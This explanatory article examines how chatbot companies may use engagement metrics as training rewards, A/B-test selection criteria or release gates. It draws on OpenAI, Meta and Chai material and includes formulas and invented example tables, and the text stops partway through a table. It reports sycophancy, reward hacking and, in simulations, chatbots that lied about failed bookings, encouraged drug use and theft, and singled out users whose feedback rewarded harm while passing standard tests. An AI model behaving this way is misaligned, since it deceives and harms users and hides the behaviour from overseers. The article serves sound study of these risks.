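# What leaks, lawsuits and press reports can show about whether chatbots are trained for engagement

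## How engagement metrics enter the making of a chatbot

Journalists and critics often describe ChatGPT and other chatbots as "optimized for engagement". An engagement metric measures how much people use a product, such as the share of users who return the next day, the length of a session or the number of messages per day. The phrase implies that a company built its chatbot to raise these numbers, but it leaves open how. Engineers may have used the numbers as a score during training, so that the model changed in ways that raised them. They may have trained several versions on something else, tested them on users and kept the one people used most. Or managers may have used the numbers only to block the release of new versions that reduced usage. A company could do any one of these without doing the other two.

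Press coverage seldom distinguishes between using engagement metrics to train a chatbot, to choose between versions and to decide whether to release one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates", which could describe any of the three. The headline of Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* implies that OpenAI used to do so. The article covers OpenAI's post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), in which the company rejects "time spent or clicks" as its measure of success and adds that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. The post does not connect any of these figures to any of the three uses.

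### From base model to release

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that April. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) The paper describes the steps in releasing a new ChatGPT model. The process starts with a base model, which has learned in pretraining to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. A base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, and since nobody is chatting with it yet, there is no usage to measure.

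Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it produces responses similar to a broad set of good ones written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, the developer's system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. At OpenAI, the rating combines several reward signals, some of which count more than others. The company says these signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models are meant to behave), and whether users like them. People cannot rate every response, so developers usually train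 a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give.

To make an update, OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into one candidate model for release. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year.

OpenAI then tests the candidate model without involving the public. Offline evaluations run it through fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation. Internal experts talk with it at length, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests miss. Safety evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025, the tests that could do so dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were used mainly to track progress.

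Ordinary users first become involved in the A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. OpenAI offers the candidate model to a small number of people and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and "usage patterns". Staff weigh all of this and decide whether to launch. After launch, they monitor early usage and user feedback, and can still rewrite the model's standing instructions or restore the previous version.

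### Training reward, selection criterion, release gate

An engagement metric can enter this sequence at three points. One is post-training, before a candidate exists, where the metric serves as a training reward. A return rate is hard to use directly as a reward, because the developer doesn't know until the next day whether a user came back, and the return follows a whole conversation rather than a single response. Developers usually get around this by training a reward model on logs of past conversations to predict from a response whether the user will return or keep writing. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour responses with high predictions, whatever those responses have in common.

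When a company uses an engagement metric as a selection criterion, it compares the finished candidates' usage figures after an A/B test and prefers the candidate with the best ones. This doesn't change the candidates' weights. If the metric is a release gate, a candidate must reach some level of usage, or at least not fall below the current model, before the company releases it.

Suppose that 40% of the current model's users return the next day, and that the rates for three candidate models are 39%, 41% and 43%. A company that selects on return rate releases the 43% candidate. A company that uses return rate only as a gate, requiring a candidate to do no worse than the current model, rejects the 39% candidate but can release the 41% one, perhaps because it makes fewer factual errors. Neither company uses these rates to change a candidate. A company that trains on predicted return changes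 the model itself, and may end up with a fourth candidate that behaves differently from the other three.

Selection and gating are nearly the same when there is only one candidate, since comparing it with the current model both picks a winner and decides whether the candidate passes. They still differ in the rule the company applies. In selection, higher usage counts in the candidate's favour, while in gating, usage matters only if it is lower.

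### Engagement and approval

Much of the confusion about training comes from approval feedback, a different kind of data in which users judge a response with a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. Users give this feedback deliberately and about something in particular, while engagement metrics accumulate whether or not they have an opinion. Approval can be high when engagement is low, or low when engagement is high. Someone who gets the right answer at once may tap the thumbs-up and leave after a very short session; as OpenAI puts it, "less time in the product is a sign it worked." Someone else may spend an hour and dozens of messages correcting a chatbot that keeps getting a spreadsheet formula wrong, and approve of none of the replies.

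Engineers do merge the two, however. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on training chatbots with signals from live users, counts as "user feedback" thumbs ratings, the sentiment of the user's next message, whether the user continues the conversation and whether the user comes back the next day. Its method trains on heart reactions, a form of approval. One stated reason for choosing hearts is that they correlate with engagement and with retention, the rate at which users return. The chatbot is therefore not trained on engagement itself, but engagement helped determine which kind of approval it is trained on.

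The distinction between approval and usage also matters when reading OpenAI's account. Its list of reward signals includes whether users like the answers, which is a measure of approval. Usage appears later, among the A/B test results, in the same list as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI does not acknowledge training on usage in that passage, though a reader who treats all of these signals as "user data" will think it does.

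### One system with all three roles

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of a chatbot built for engagement. It covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and describes the models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". But the main reward in their reinforcement learning comes from a reward model that learned from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses and ranked them by how engaging they found them. These rankings are neither usage data nor approval feedback, since the annotators are not the product's users.

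Usage data did enter the training indirectly. The team built models to predict several user signals, including whether a user would send another message within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. The paper first presents such predictions as auxiliary parts of the reward, then reports that they were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because the chatbot could too easily exploit their biases. For instance, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model could score well by being effusive. Nie and colleagues instead used the two predictions in a milder technique, rejection sampling. The system generates several responses to a prompt, ranks them by score, and adds the best one to the fine-tuning examples if it is good enough. The predicted chance of another message therefore still acts as a weak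 training reward, because it helps select the examples that the next version imitates.

The other two roles are simpler. For each update, the team ran a week-long A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old, and judged success by two engagement metrics. "Breadth" is the share of periods in the week in which a user was active, averaged over all users in a group; "depth" is the average amount of use among those who used the product at all. The team tested its training methods the same way. When one reinforcement learning algorithm produced a model with 1.52% more breadth than another algorithm did, the team switched to it, so a usage metric influenced later versions without being used to score responses. Engagement also served as a gate, since the versions that preceded the public launch in July 2024 had to meet launch thresholds for engagement and for how well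 the characters followed their instructions.

So even when a company's own engineers write that they optimize directly for engagement metrics, it would be a mistake to take this to mean reinforcement learning on return rates. Meta's practice also doesn't show what OpenAI does. Meta built these characters for entertainment and social connection, and a company that sells a general assistant may use the same metrics differently.

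### Uses outside the three roles

Companies also collect and act on engagement metrics in ways that don't affect how a model is trained or whether it is released. The simplest is to track usage on a dashboard. OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the investigation that The Decoder summarized. Nearly every consumer software company keeps such counts, so keeping them is weak evidence that a company uses engagement metrics for anything else.

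Growth targets are slightly stronger evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent employees a message linking to a memo with the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that the company also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents daily and weekly user counts as evidence of commercial growth. Such targets give staff a motive to favour models that people return to. But staff could also pursue them through marketing, lower prices or new features, and the targets alone do not show which methods they used.

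Some uses of engagement metrics are diagnostic. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated complaints that it had got worse. The team trained predictive models to relate hourly user retention to the software version, the time of day, the hardware that served the request and other factors. Separate tests found slight performance problems on older hardware, the retention analysis gave this finding some support, and the team took the machines out of service. If an internal document about this work mentioned a "model trained on retention", the phrase could accurately refer to one of these diagnostic models rather than to a model that users talk to.

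A system prompt is the standing text that a company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. An instruction to end each answer with a follow-up question could lengthen conversations right away, without any change to the model's weights. Product features are even further removed from the model. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* covers leaked guidelines for a feature that lets Meta's characters write first to people who have already talked to them. Its stated purpose is to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Meta does train its chatbots to write these messages, but retention is the reason for the feature, and Engadget doesn't mention the messages being scored by how many users return. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions are also a product feature, and they presumably shorten some sessions.

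The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* notes that companies can A/B test prompts and features as well as models. Evidence that a company "tests for retention" may therefore refer to a test of a feature, such as a new button, and showing that the test involved a model requires another document.

### Why the role matters

Who is to blame, and for which decision, depends on how the metric was used. Engineers who put predicted usage into the reward made it part of the model's training objective, and they bear some responsibility for the habits the model acquires, even if they foresaw none of them. If usage was a criterion for choosing between candidate models, responsibility depends on what the people choosing knew about the other candidates and why they let usage outweigh it. If usage was a gate that updates had to pass, the failing may be a missing test, because an update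 can meet an engagement threshold and still do harm that nobody required a test for.

The remedy also depends on how the metric entered. If the trouble came from a training reward, removing that signal from future runs won't fix the current model, so the company has to retrain it or return to an earlier one. If the company chose the wrong candidate for release, the fix may be quicker, because the runner-up may still exist. If the launch criteria were at fault, the company needs to change them. In May 2025 OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. That commitment changes its launch criteria but not its training rewards. If a regulator banned engagement metrics only "in training", a company could still train ten candidates and release the most habit-forming one.

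The metric's role also affects what behaviour to expect. Reinforcement learning scores a great many responses and repeatedly adjusts the weights, so it can find ways of raising the score that nobody had in mind. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that an A/B test is a far weaker force, because a decision to ship or not supplies one bit of information per proposed update, and even a choice among eight candidates supplies at most three. The post lists behaviours that such selection might still favour, including flattery, needless follow-up questions and a reluctance to admit ignorance, but its author doubts that A/B testing had done much to shape models by late 2025. The bit count is a sound argument about how finely selection can shape a model over time, but it doesn't limit the damage from a single choice. If one candidate happens to be far more flattering than the rest,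 a single decision can release it to everybody. An observer can infer least from a gate, since a model can clear a usage threshold by being useful, by being flattering, or by hardly differing from the previous version.

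## Engagement metrics as a training reward

Putting an engagement metric into the training reward takes more engineering than the other two ways of using one. A company logs what users do, turns the logs into labels, trains a reward model to predict the labels, combines that model's score with other scores, and uses the total to update the chatbot.

### From user logs to an updated chatbot

The logs can be simple. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a dataset of 50 million rows from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Each row contains a conversation up to one of the chatbot's responses, the turn number, the number of messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a different response, and a star rating if the user gave one.

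Engineers then decide which rows count as successes, and so what "engaging" means in training. Chai labelled a response 1 if the user sent at least K further messages and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, any reply makes the response a success. With K = 2, which Chai found worked better, the last two responses before the user left both count as failures. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried other labels in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using logs from BlenderBot, an experimental Meta chatbot. One label was whether the user's next message had at least 20 words.

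A reward model learns to predict the labels. If they are comparisons between two responses, engineers usually use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

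If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that A is chosen is σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons. Nie and colleagues used this formula for the main reward in Meta's character chatbots, where x includes the character's description and the conversation so far.

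Usage logs rarely contain comparisons, because a user normally sees one response and either replies or doesn't. For such data, engineers train a classifier to estimate the probability p that some event follows the response:

p(x, y) = σ(u(x, y)), with loss −[s·log p + (1 − s)·log(1 − p)]

Here u is the classifier's raw score, and s is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same formula works for "replied within ten minutes", "left a heart" and "came back the next day", with s taken from a different column for each.

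Without paired comparisons, it is harder to tell how much the chatbot's response affected the outcome. Two responses to the same prompt differ only in what the chatbot wrote, while two rows of a log also differ in the user, the topic and everything said before. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, tries to measure how much accuracy is lost. The researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, dropped one response from each pair, labelled the other good or bad, and trained a classifier on what was left. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better response than a reward model trained on both responses. The experiment probably understates the problem in a live product, because its labels still came from people judging the responses, whereas a user may stop replying for an unrelated reason, such as their bus arriving.

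Companies usually combine several scores, most simply as a weighted sum:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

Each r is one reward model's score for the response, and each w is a weight the engineers choose. Suppose a user asks which of two phone plans is cheaper. Response A names the cheaper plan and shows the calculation. Response B says it depends and asks how much data the user needs.

| | Helpfulness | Predicted chance of a reply | R with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | R with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
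|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Training reinforces A with the first pair of weights and B with the second. B is 0.4 ahead on predicted replies and 0.2 behind on helpfulness, so it gets the higher total reward when the weight on replies is more than half the weight on helpfulness. The logs, labels and reward models are the same in both cases. The scale of the scores also matters. If the helpfulness model scored responses out of ten, giving A 8 and B 6, the weights 0.6 and 0.4 would favour A again. Readers can therefore learn little from a statement that engagement was "40% of the reward" unless they also know the range of each score.

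In the last step, reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to give the responses with the highest R for each prompt, while a penalty limits how far it drifts from the starting model. The company can then release the new version, log its conversations and repeat the process. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more engagement depth (average use among active users) than training on prompts from earlier versions. User logs can thus supply the prompts for a training run even if nothing that users did counts towards the reward.

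### Why return visits are hard to use

Irvine and colleagues point out that it takes 30 days to measure 30-day retention, and that the users in the test must keep the same chatbot throughout. Meta released new versions of its character model roughly every three to six weeks in late 2024 and early 2025, so a 30-day retention measurement would often have described a model that was already out of use.

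A return is also recorded per user, not per response. Suppose someone receives 40 responses on Monday. The simplest labelling gives all 40 a 1 if the person comes back on Tuesday and a 0 if not, however good or bad each response was. A reward model can average out some of this noise with enough data, but each label carries very little information about its response. Pang and colleagues could not train a useful predictor even of how many turns a conversation had left, which is a much nearer event. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* likewise warns that very long-term signals such as retention "can be much more difficult to model effectively".

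People also come back for reasons unrelated to their last session. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper on recommendations at Pinterest, gives the example of a user who returns for a different purpose, a visit the system shouldn't credit to the earlier session. Chatbot users may return because they have an essay due, or stay away because it's a holiday.

Companies can train recommender systems on return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that learned to minimise the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. To account for outside causes, the researchers divided the actual time by a predicted one. They also trained separate policies for very active and less active users, because very active users return sooner whatever they see. The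 true reward arrived hours or days late, so they added immediate rewards for watch time, likes and comments. After more than 100 days of live testing, next-day retention was 0.053% higher than with the older method, and daily active users were up 0.2%. These gains are tiny, but Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01% change in retention statistically significant on a platform of that size.

Kuaishou's problem was also easier than a chatbot developer's, because its policy chose only eight numbers for each request, while a chatbot chooses every word of its reply. The numbers set how much predictions such as "will like" or "will watch to the end" counted in ranking the videos. None of the chatbot papers discussed here used return visits as a training reward, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* lists retention among the signals to explore in future. A company may have trained a chatbot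 on return visits without publishing the work, but a claim that it did needs more specific evidence than a claim that it trained on replies or thumbs-ups.

### What companies reward instead

The usual solution is to find an earlier signal that predicts return and that the system can tie to particular content. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looks for such signals. The team took people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded two weeks of use on at least three days a week. About 4% of these users made that change. Saving images and following one image to related ones were good predictors. Clicks seemed to predict the change too, but the relationship turned negative once the team adjusted for how much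 each person had seen. The team then built rewards from the stronger predictors, such as a sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots in the rest of a session, with earlier ones counting for more.

Session length also looked promising. Pinterest users whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than those with shorter sessions. Wang and colleagues note that this observation is not evidence that longer sessions cause people to return sooner. People who like Pinterest may both stay longer and return sooner.

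Chai's results are a reason to doubt the obvious substitute for a chatbot, which is conversation length or its simplest component, whether the user replies. Irvine and colleagues ran a 30-day test comparing three reward models with a chatbot that had none. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the response without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

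| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so a team using conversation length as a proxy for retention would have picked the worst of them.

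Rewarding a chatbot for getting replies can also change what it says. Pang and colleagues found that choosing BlenderBot's responses by their predicted chance of getting a reply raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because provoked users answer back. Crowdworkers didn't prefer these responses to the originals. When the researchers instead chose responses by the predicted chance of a joyful reply of at least five words, the controversial share fell to 8.5% and crowdworkers preferred the new responses to the originals.

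A reward for longer conversations might also favour romance. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Romance may not have caused the extra length, since people who want a romantic partner may talk for hours regardless. A reward model would still score romantic messages highly, because it learns whatever correlations its logs contain. However, the participants were unusually heavy users, some with tens of thousands of messages, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary logs.

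### Chatbots that learned from users

The published chatbot systems differ both in what they rewarded and in what the score changed.

| System | Signal in the reward | What the score changed | Measured only as an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai (Irvine and colleagues) | Replies, requests for another response, star ratings | Which response the user saw | Conversation length, retention |
| BlenderBot (Pang and colleagues) | Replies, and the length or tone of the next message | Which response the evaluators saw | Crowdworkers' preferences, controversial or unfriendly content |
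| Meta AI (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) | Heart reactions, plus annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety | The chatbot's weights | Use of farewells and follow-up questions |
| Meta's AI characters (Nie and colleagues) | Annotators' rankings; predicted replies and thumbs-ups helped choose fine-tuning examples | The chatbot's weights | Engagement breadth and depth |

Chai's system is the one most plainly built for engagement, but it didn't use a training reward in the strict sense because it never changed the chatbot's weights. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, wrote four responses at each turn, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Irvine and colleagues present this as a first step towards reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on 12 million rows of data made conversations about 51% longer, and the largest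 increase in the paper is 70%. The paper came out with several figures left blank, so its smaller findings deserve some caution. The main retention test is more reliable because the paper's retention tests compared groups of at least 10,000 new users for a month.

The Meta AI project did train the chatbot itself, but the new signal was approval feedback. Users of the assistant left a heart on about one message in a thousand. The team trained a classifier to predict hearts on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%. It then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three tasks rather than combining three scores for one response. In an A/B test with at least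 a million prompts per version, the smaller weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

The assistant also said goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the largest weight on hearts, which sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the reward model had learned this association. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In this case, rewarding approval pushed the assistant towards ending conversations, whereas rewarding replies would presumably have done the opposite. The team had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but the correlation was modest. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points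 higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The paper doesn't report whether users of the heart-trained versions came back more often.

The largest gain in breadth (how often users were active) from one version of Meta's AI characters to the next was 8.8%, and the largest gain in depth was 19.4%. Not all of the gains between versions came from the reward. Version 9 gained 1.73% in breadth, and Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% gain to image generation, which was new in that version.

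Problems besides effusive goodbyes led the team to keep predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to clarifying questions, so the classifier scored long answers above questions. Thumbs-ups were also more common in some activities than in others, so a classifier could predict them well by recognising the activity, such as romantic role-play, without judging the response.

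Even the annotator-based reward became misleading when the team optimized for it too heavily. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred version 12's responses to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and set a ceiling of 65% on this win rate. The ceiling is a rule of thumb at best, since version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Still, version 12 shows that a training reward can rise while the metric it stands for falls, so a fall in engagement after an update doesn't prove that the developer wasn't training for it.

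### Experiments with simulated users

Some of the more worrying results come from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a good or bad label for each response, not a comparison between two responses. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and simulated users disliked hearing about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it.

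Williams and colleagues then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but still gave the rest sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of their trips.

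These experiments used simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers designed those users to reward bad behaviour, and they call this design unrealistic in one setting. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of users whose feedback rewards harm, but not how common such people are, or whether rewarding return visits instead of approval feedback would have the same effect.

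El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extended this work to sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They trained two small models to win over simulated audiences and found that misleading or harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest rise was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%. The two exceptions were in the other model's social media posts, where disinformation fell by 15% or 29%, depending on the training method. El and Zou describe the first model's success as a 7.5% boost in engagement, but the simulated readers were choosing between two posts, so this figure too measures something closer to approval than to use. In a separate check on the sales task, real people preferred the trained model's pitches 56% of the time.

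The effects seen in live products have been milder so far. Meta AI's assistant, when trained on heart reactions, became more cheerful and said goodbye too often, and its rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to about 12.8%. The best-known case, OpenAI's thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o in April 2025, also involved approval. But harm to 2% of users would be hard to see in averages over all users, so the Meta AI results don't rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

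### The traces that training leaves

A company that trains on engagement creates records at every step, but many of them, such as data schemas (lists of the fields in a dataset), are ambiguous on their own. Chai's schema has a field for the number of later messages, but a company could work that out from almost any chat log with timestamps. A dataset that records, for each response, whether the user came back the next day is more suggestive, because a usage dashboard doesn't need that level of detail. But an analyst might have built it to study retention and never passed it to the people who train the model.

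The training files may not show where the labels came from. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers who fine-tune its models, sets out a file format in which each line contains a prompt, a preferred response and a non-preferred one. The format has no field for why one response was preferred. Files built from annotators' choices, thumbs-ups or predicted return visits would all look the same, so an investigator also needs the script that built the file or a document that defines the label. The settings for the training job list the file, the starting model and the method, so they connect a particular dataset to a particular model. OpenAI's internal systems may use other formats, but they have to record much the same information somewhere.

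The most informative single document is probably the reward configuration of the released version, which lists the reward models and their weights. The version matters because configurations can be nearly identical, as they were for the three versions of Meta AI, and still differ in whether they reward engagement. One of the three gave hearts a weight of zero. The existence of a reward model is weaker evidence, since companies also use reward models for forecasting. Meta's heart predictor, for instance, had a correlation of 0.95 with the A/B test results of ten versions of the assistant, none of which had been trained directly on hearts.

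Training logs record how the scores changed during a run. A rising score for predicted replies doesn't prove that the chatbot was trained on it, because scores tend to move together. Nie and colleagues found that predicted replies and thumbs-ups correlated strongly with their annotator-based reward, and that all of them rose from version 7 to version 12. A log that lists the total reward next to each component is much better evidence. If the total is a weighted sum, anyone with enough rows can calculate the weights from it, even without the configuration file.

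Engineers' notes about side effects can be just as revealing. When a chatbot starts exploiting a reward, engineers have to work out which one and reduce its weight or offset it. In explaining the farewells, Meta named the heart reward and compared the weights the team had tried. If a similar note traced a chatbot's excessive questions to a reward for predicted replies, it would show that the reward had been used in training and that staff knew its effect.

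## Engagement metrics in A/B tests and release decisions

Training often produces several candidate models that score about equally well on the developer's own tests. The developer then runs an A/B test to find out how people use them, and can choose which one to release based on the results.

### How an A/B test works

The company's software randomly assigns each user to a group and gives each group a different version. Users normally keep their version for the whole test. The groups run at the same time, so a holiday or a big news story affects them all equally. Any difference in usage between the groups then comes from the versions or from chance.

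Without random assignment, usage data can mislead. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give an example from Microsoft Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to keep the product, not because errors make people stay. Similarly, if a chatbot's most loyal users receive the most flattery, that alone doesn't show that flattery made them loyal.

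Kohavi and Longbotham advise teams to compute hundreds of metrics, because some will reveal unexpected side effects, but to base the decision on a single "overall evaluation criterion". This criterion has to be measurable within a couple of weeks and still predict progress toward the company's long-term goals. For a search engine, repeat visits are a much better choice than the number of queries, since worse results force people to search again. Messages per day has the same flaw for a chatbot, because a user who gets a bad answer has to ask again. A company may therefore choose return rate because it's harder to raise by being unhelpful.

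The team also has to decide how many users it needs. For a rate such as next-day return, a common rule is:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p is the current rate, and δ is the smallest change the team wants to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ if there is one. If 40% of users return the next day and the team wants to detect a rise to 40.5%, n is 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.005², or about 150,000 users per group. Detecting a rise to 40.1% would take 25 times as many.

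Two groups of 150,000 users together make up about one in 3,000 of the 910 million weekly users that The Information reported for ChatGPT in early 2026. Most companies have far fewer users to test on. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) describes eight tests of website changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users. Even these tests were too small to measure effects on revenue per user or on the share of visitors who bought something.

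An A/B test produces an estimate with a confidence interval. If 40.0% of one group and 40.5% of the other return, the estimated difference is 0.5 percentage points. With 150,000 users in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so the team would call the difference statistically significant.

A statistically significant improvement in an A/B test can still be due to chance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, point out that many people, including vendors of testing software, think a result at the 5% level has a 5% chance of being false. The real chance also depends on how often new ideas work. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes and 100 of them really raise return rate. Well-sized tests would detect 80 of these. Of the 900 changes that do nothing, about 22 would show a significant improvement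 by chance, so about 22% of the apparent improvements would be false. If a third of the changes worked, as with ideas tested on Microsoft's platform, the figure would be 6%.

Results from small tests are much less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a newsletter's report that a web page raised conversions by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The test had only 157 visitors, of whom 15 converted, and Kohavi and colleagues estimate a 63% chance that the result was a false positive, even under generous assumptions. A leaked slide showing a huge rise in retention from a chatbot version is therefore weak evidence of the rise unless it also gives the group sizes. It may still be good evidence of what staff believed when they chose the version.

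Tests can also be too short. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least a week, to cover the weekly cycle, and longer if the novelty of a change might wear off. A one-week test might show that users enjoy a flattering chatbot, but it would not show whether they tire of it in a month or come to depend on it over a year.

### Selection and gating

Let M(c) be the return rate of candidate c, and M(current) the return rate of the model already in use. The two rules are:

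Selection: release the candidate with the highest M(c).

Gate: release c only if M(c) ≥ M(current) − m.

The margin m is the largest fall the company will accept. Selection always produces a winner, unless the company also requires the top candidate to beat the current model. A gate may pass no candidates or several, and if several pass, the company needs another criterion to choose among them.

Under the rules in Spotify's A/B testing system, a change should improve "success metrics" and must not reduce "guardrail metrics" by more than a set margin (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case the extra music takes time away from podcasts.

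A new version passes the guardrail test only if the data show that any fall in the metric is smaller than the margin, so an inconclusive result counts as a failure. Spotify also applies a weaker check, which a change fails only if the data show that a metric got worse. The two checks can give different results. Suppose a test with 5,000 users per group finds a candidate's return rate one point below the current model's, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The candidate passes the weaker check, because the fall isn't significant, but fails a guardrail with a margin of half a point. A memo stating that "retention did not significantly decline" may therefore describe only the weaker check, which a candidate is unlikely to fail in a small test.

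Kohavi and Longbotham describe an advertising experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which the team wanted to increase revenue per user without harming key engagement metrics. Putting extra links in adverts raised revenue but made the engagement metrics worse. The team then showed slightly fewer adverts per search, which removed the harm and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year. A requirement not to harm engagement can therefore change a product as well as block it, since a team whose version fails will usually adjust it and try again.

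The invented results below show how much the rule matters. The current model has a return rate of 40.0% and a helpfulness score of 70. The groups are large enough that chance has a negligible effect.

| Candidate | Next-day return | Helpfulness score | The company releases it if it chooses… |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.1% | 78 | the most helpful candidate, with no gate or with a return gate at 39.0% |
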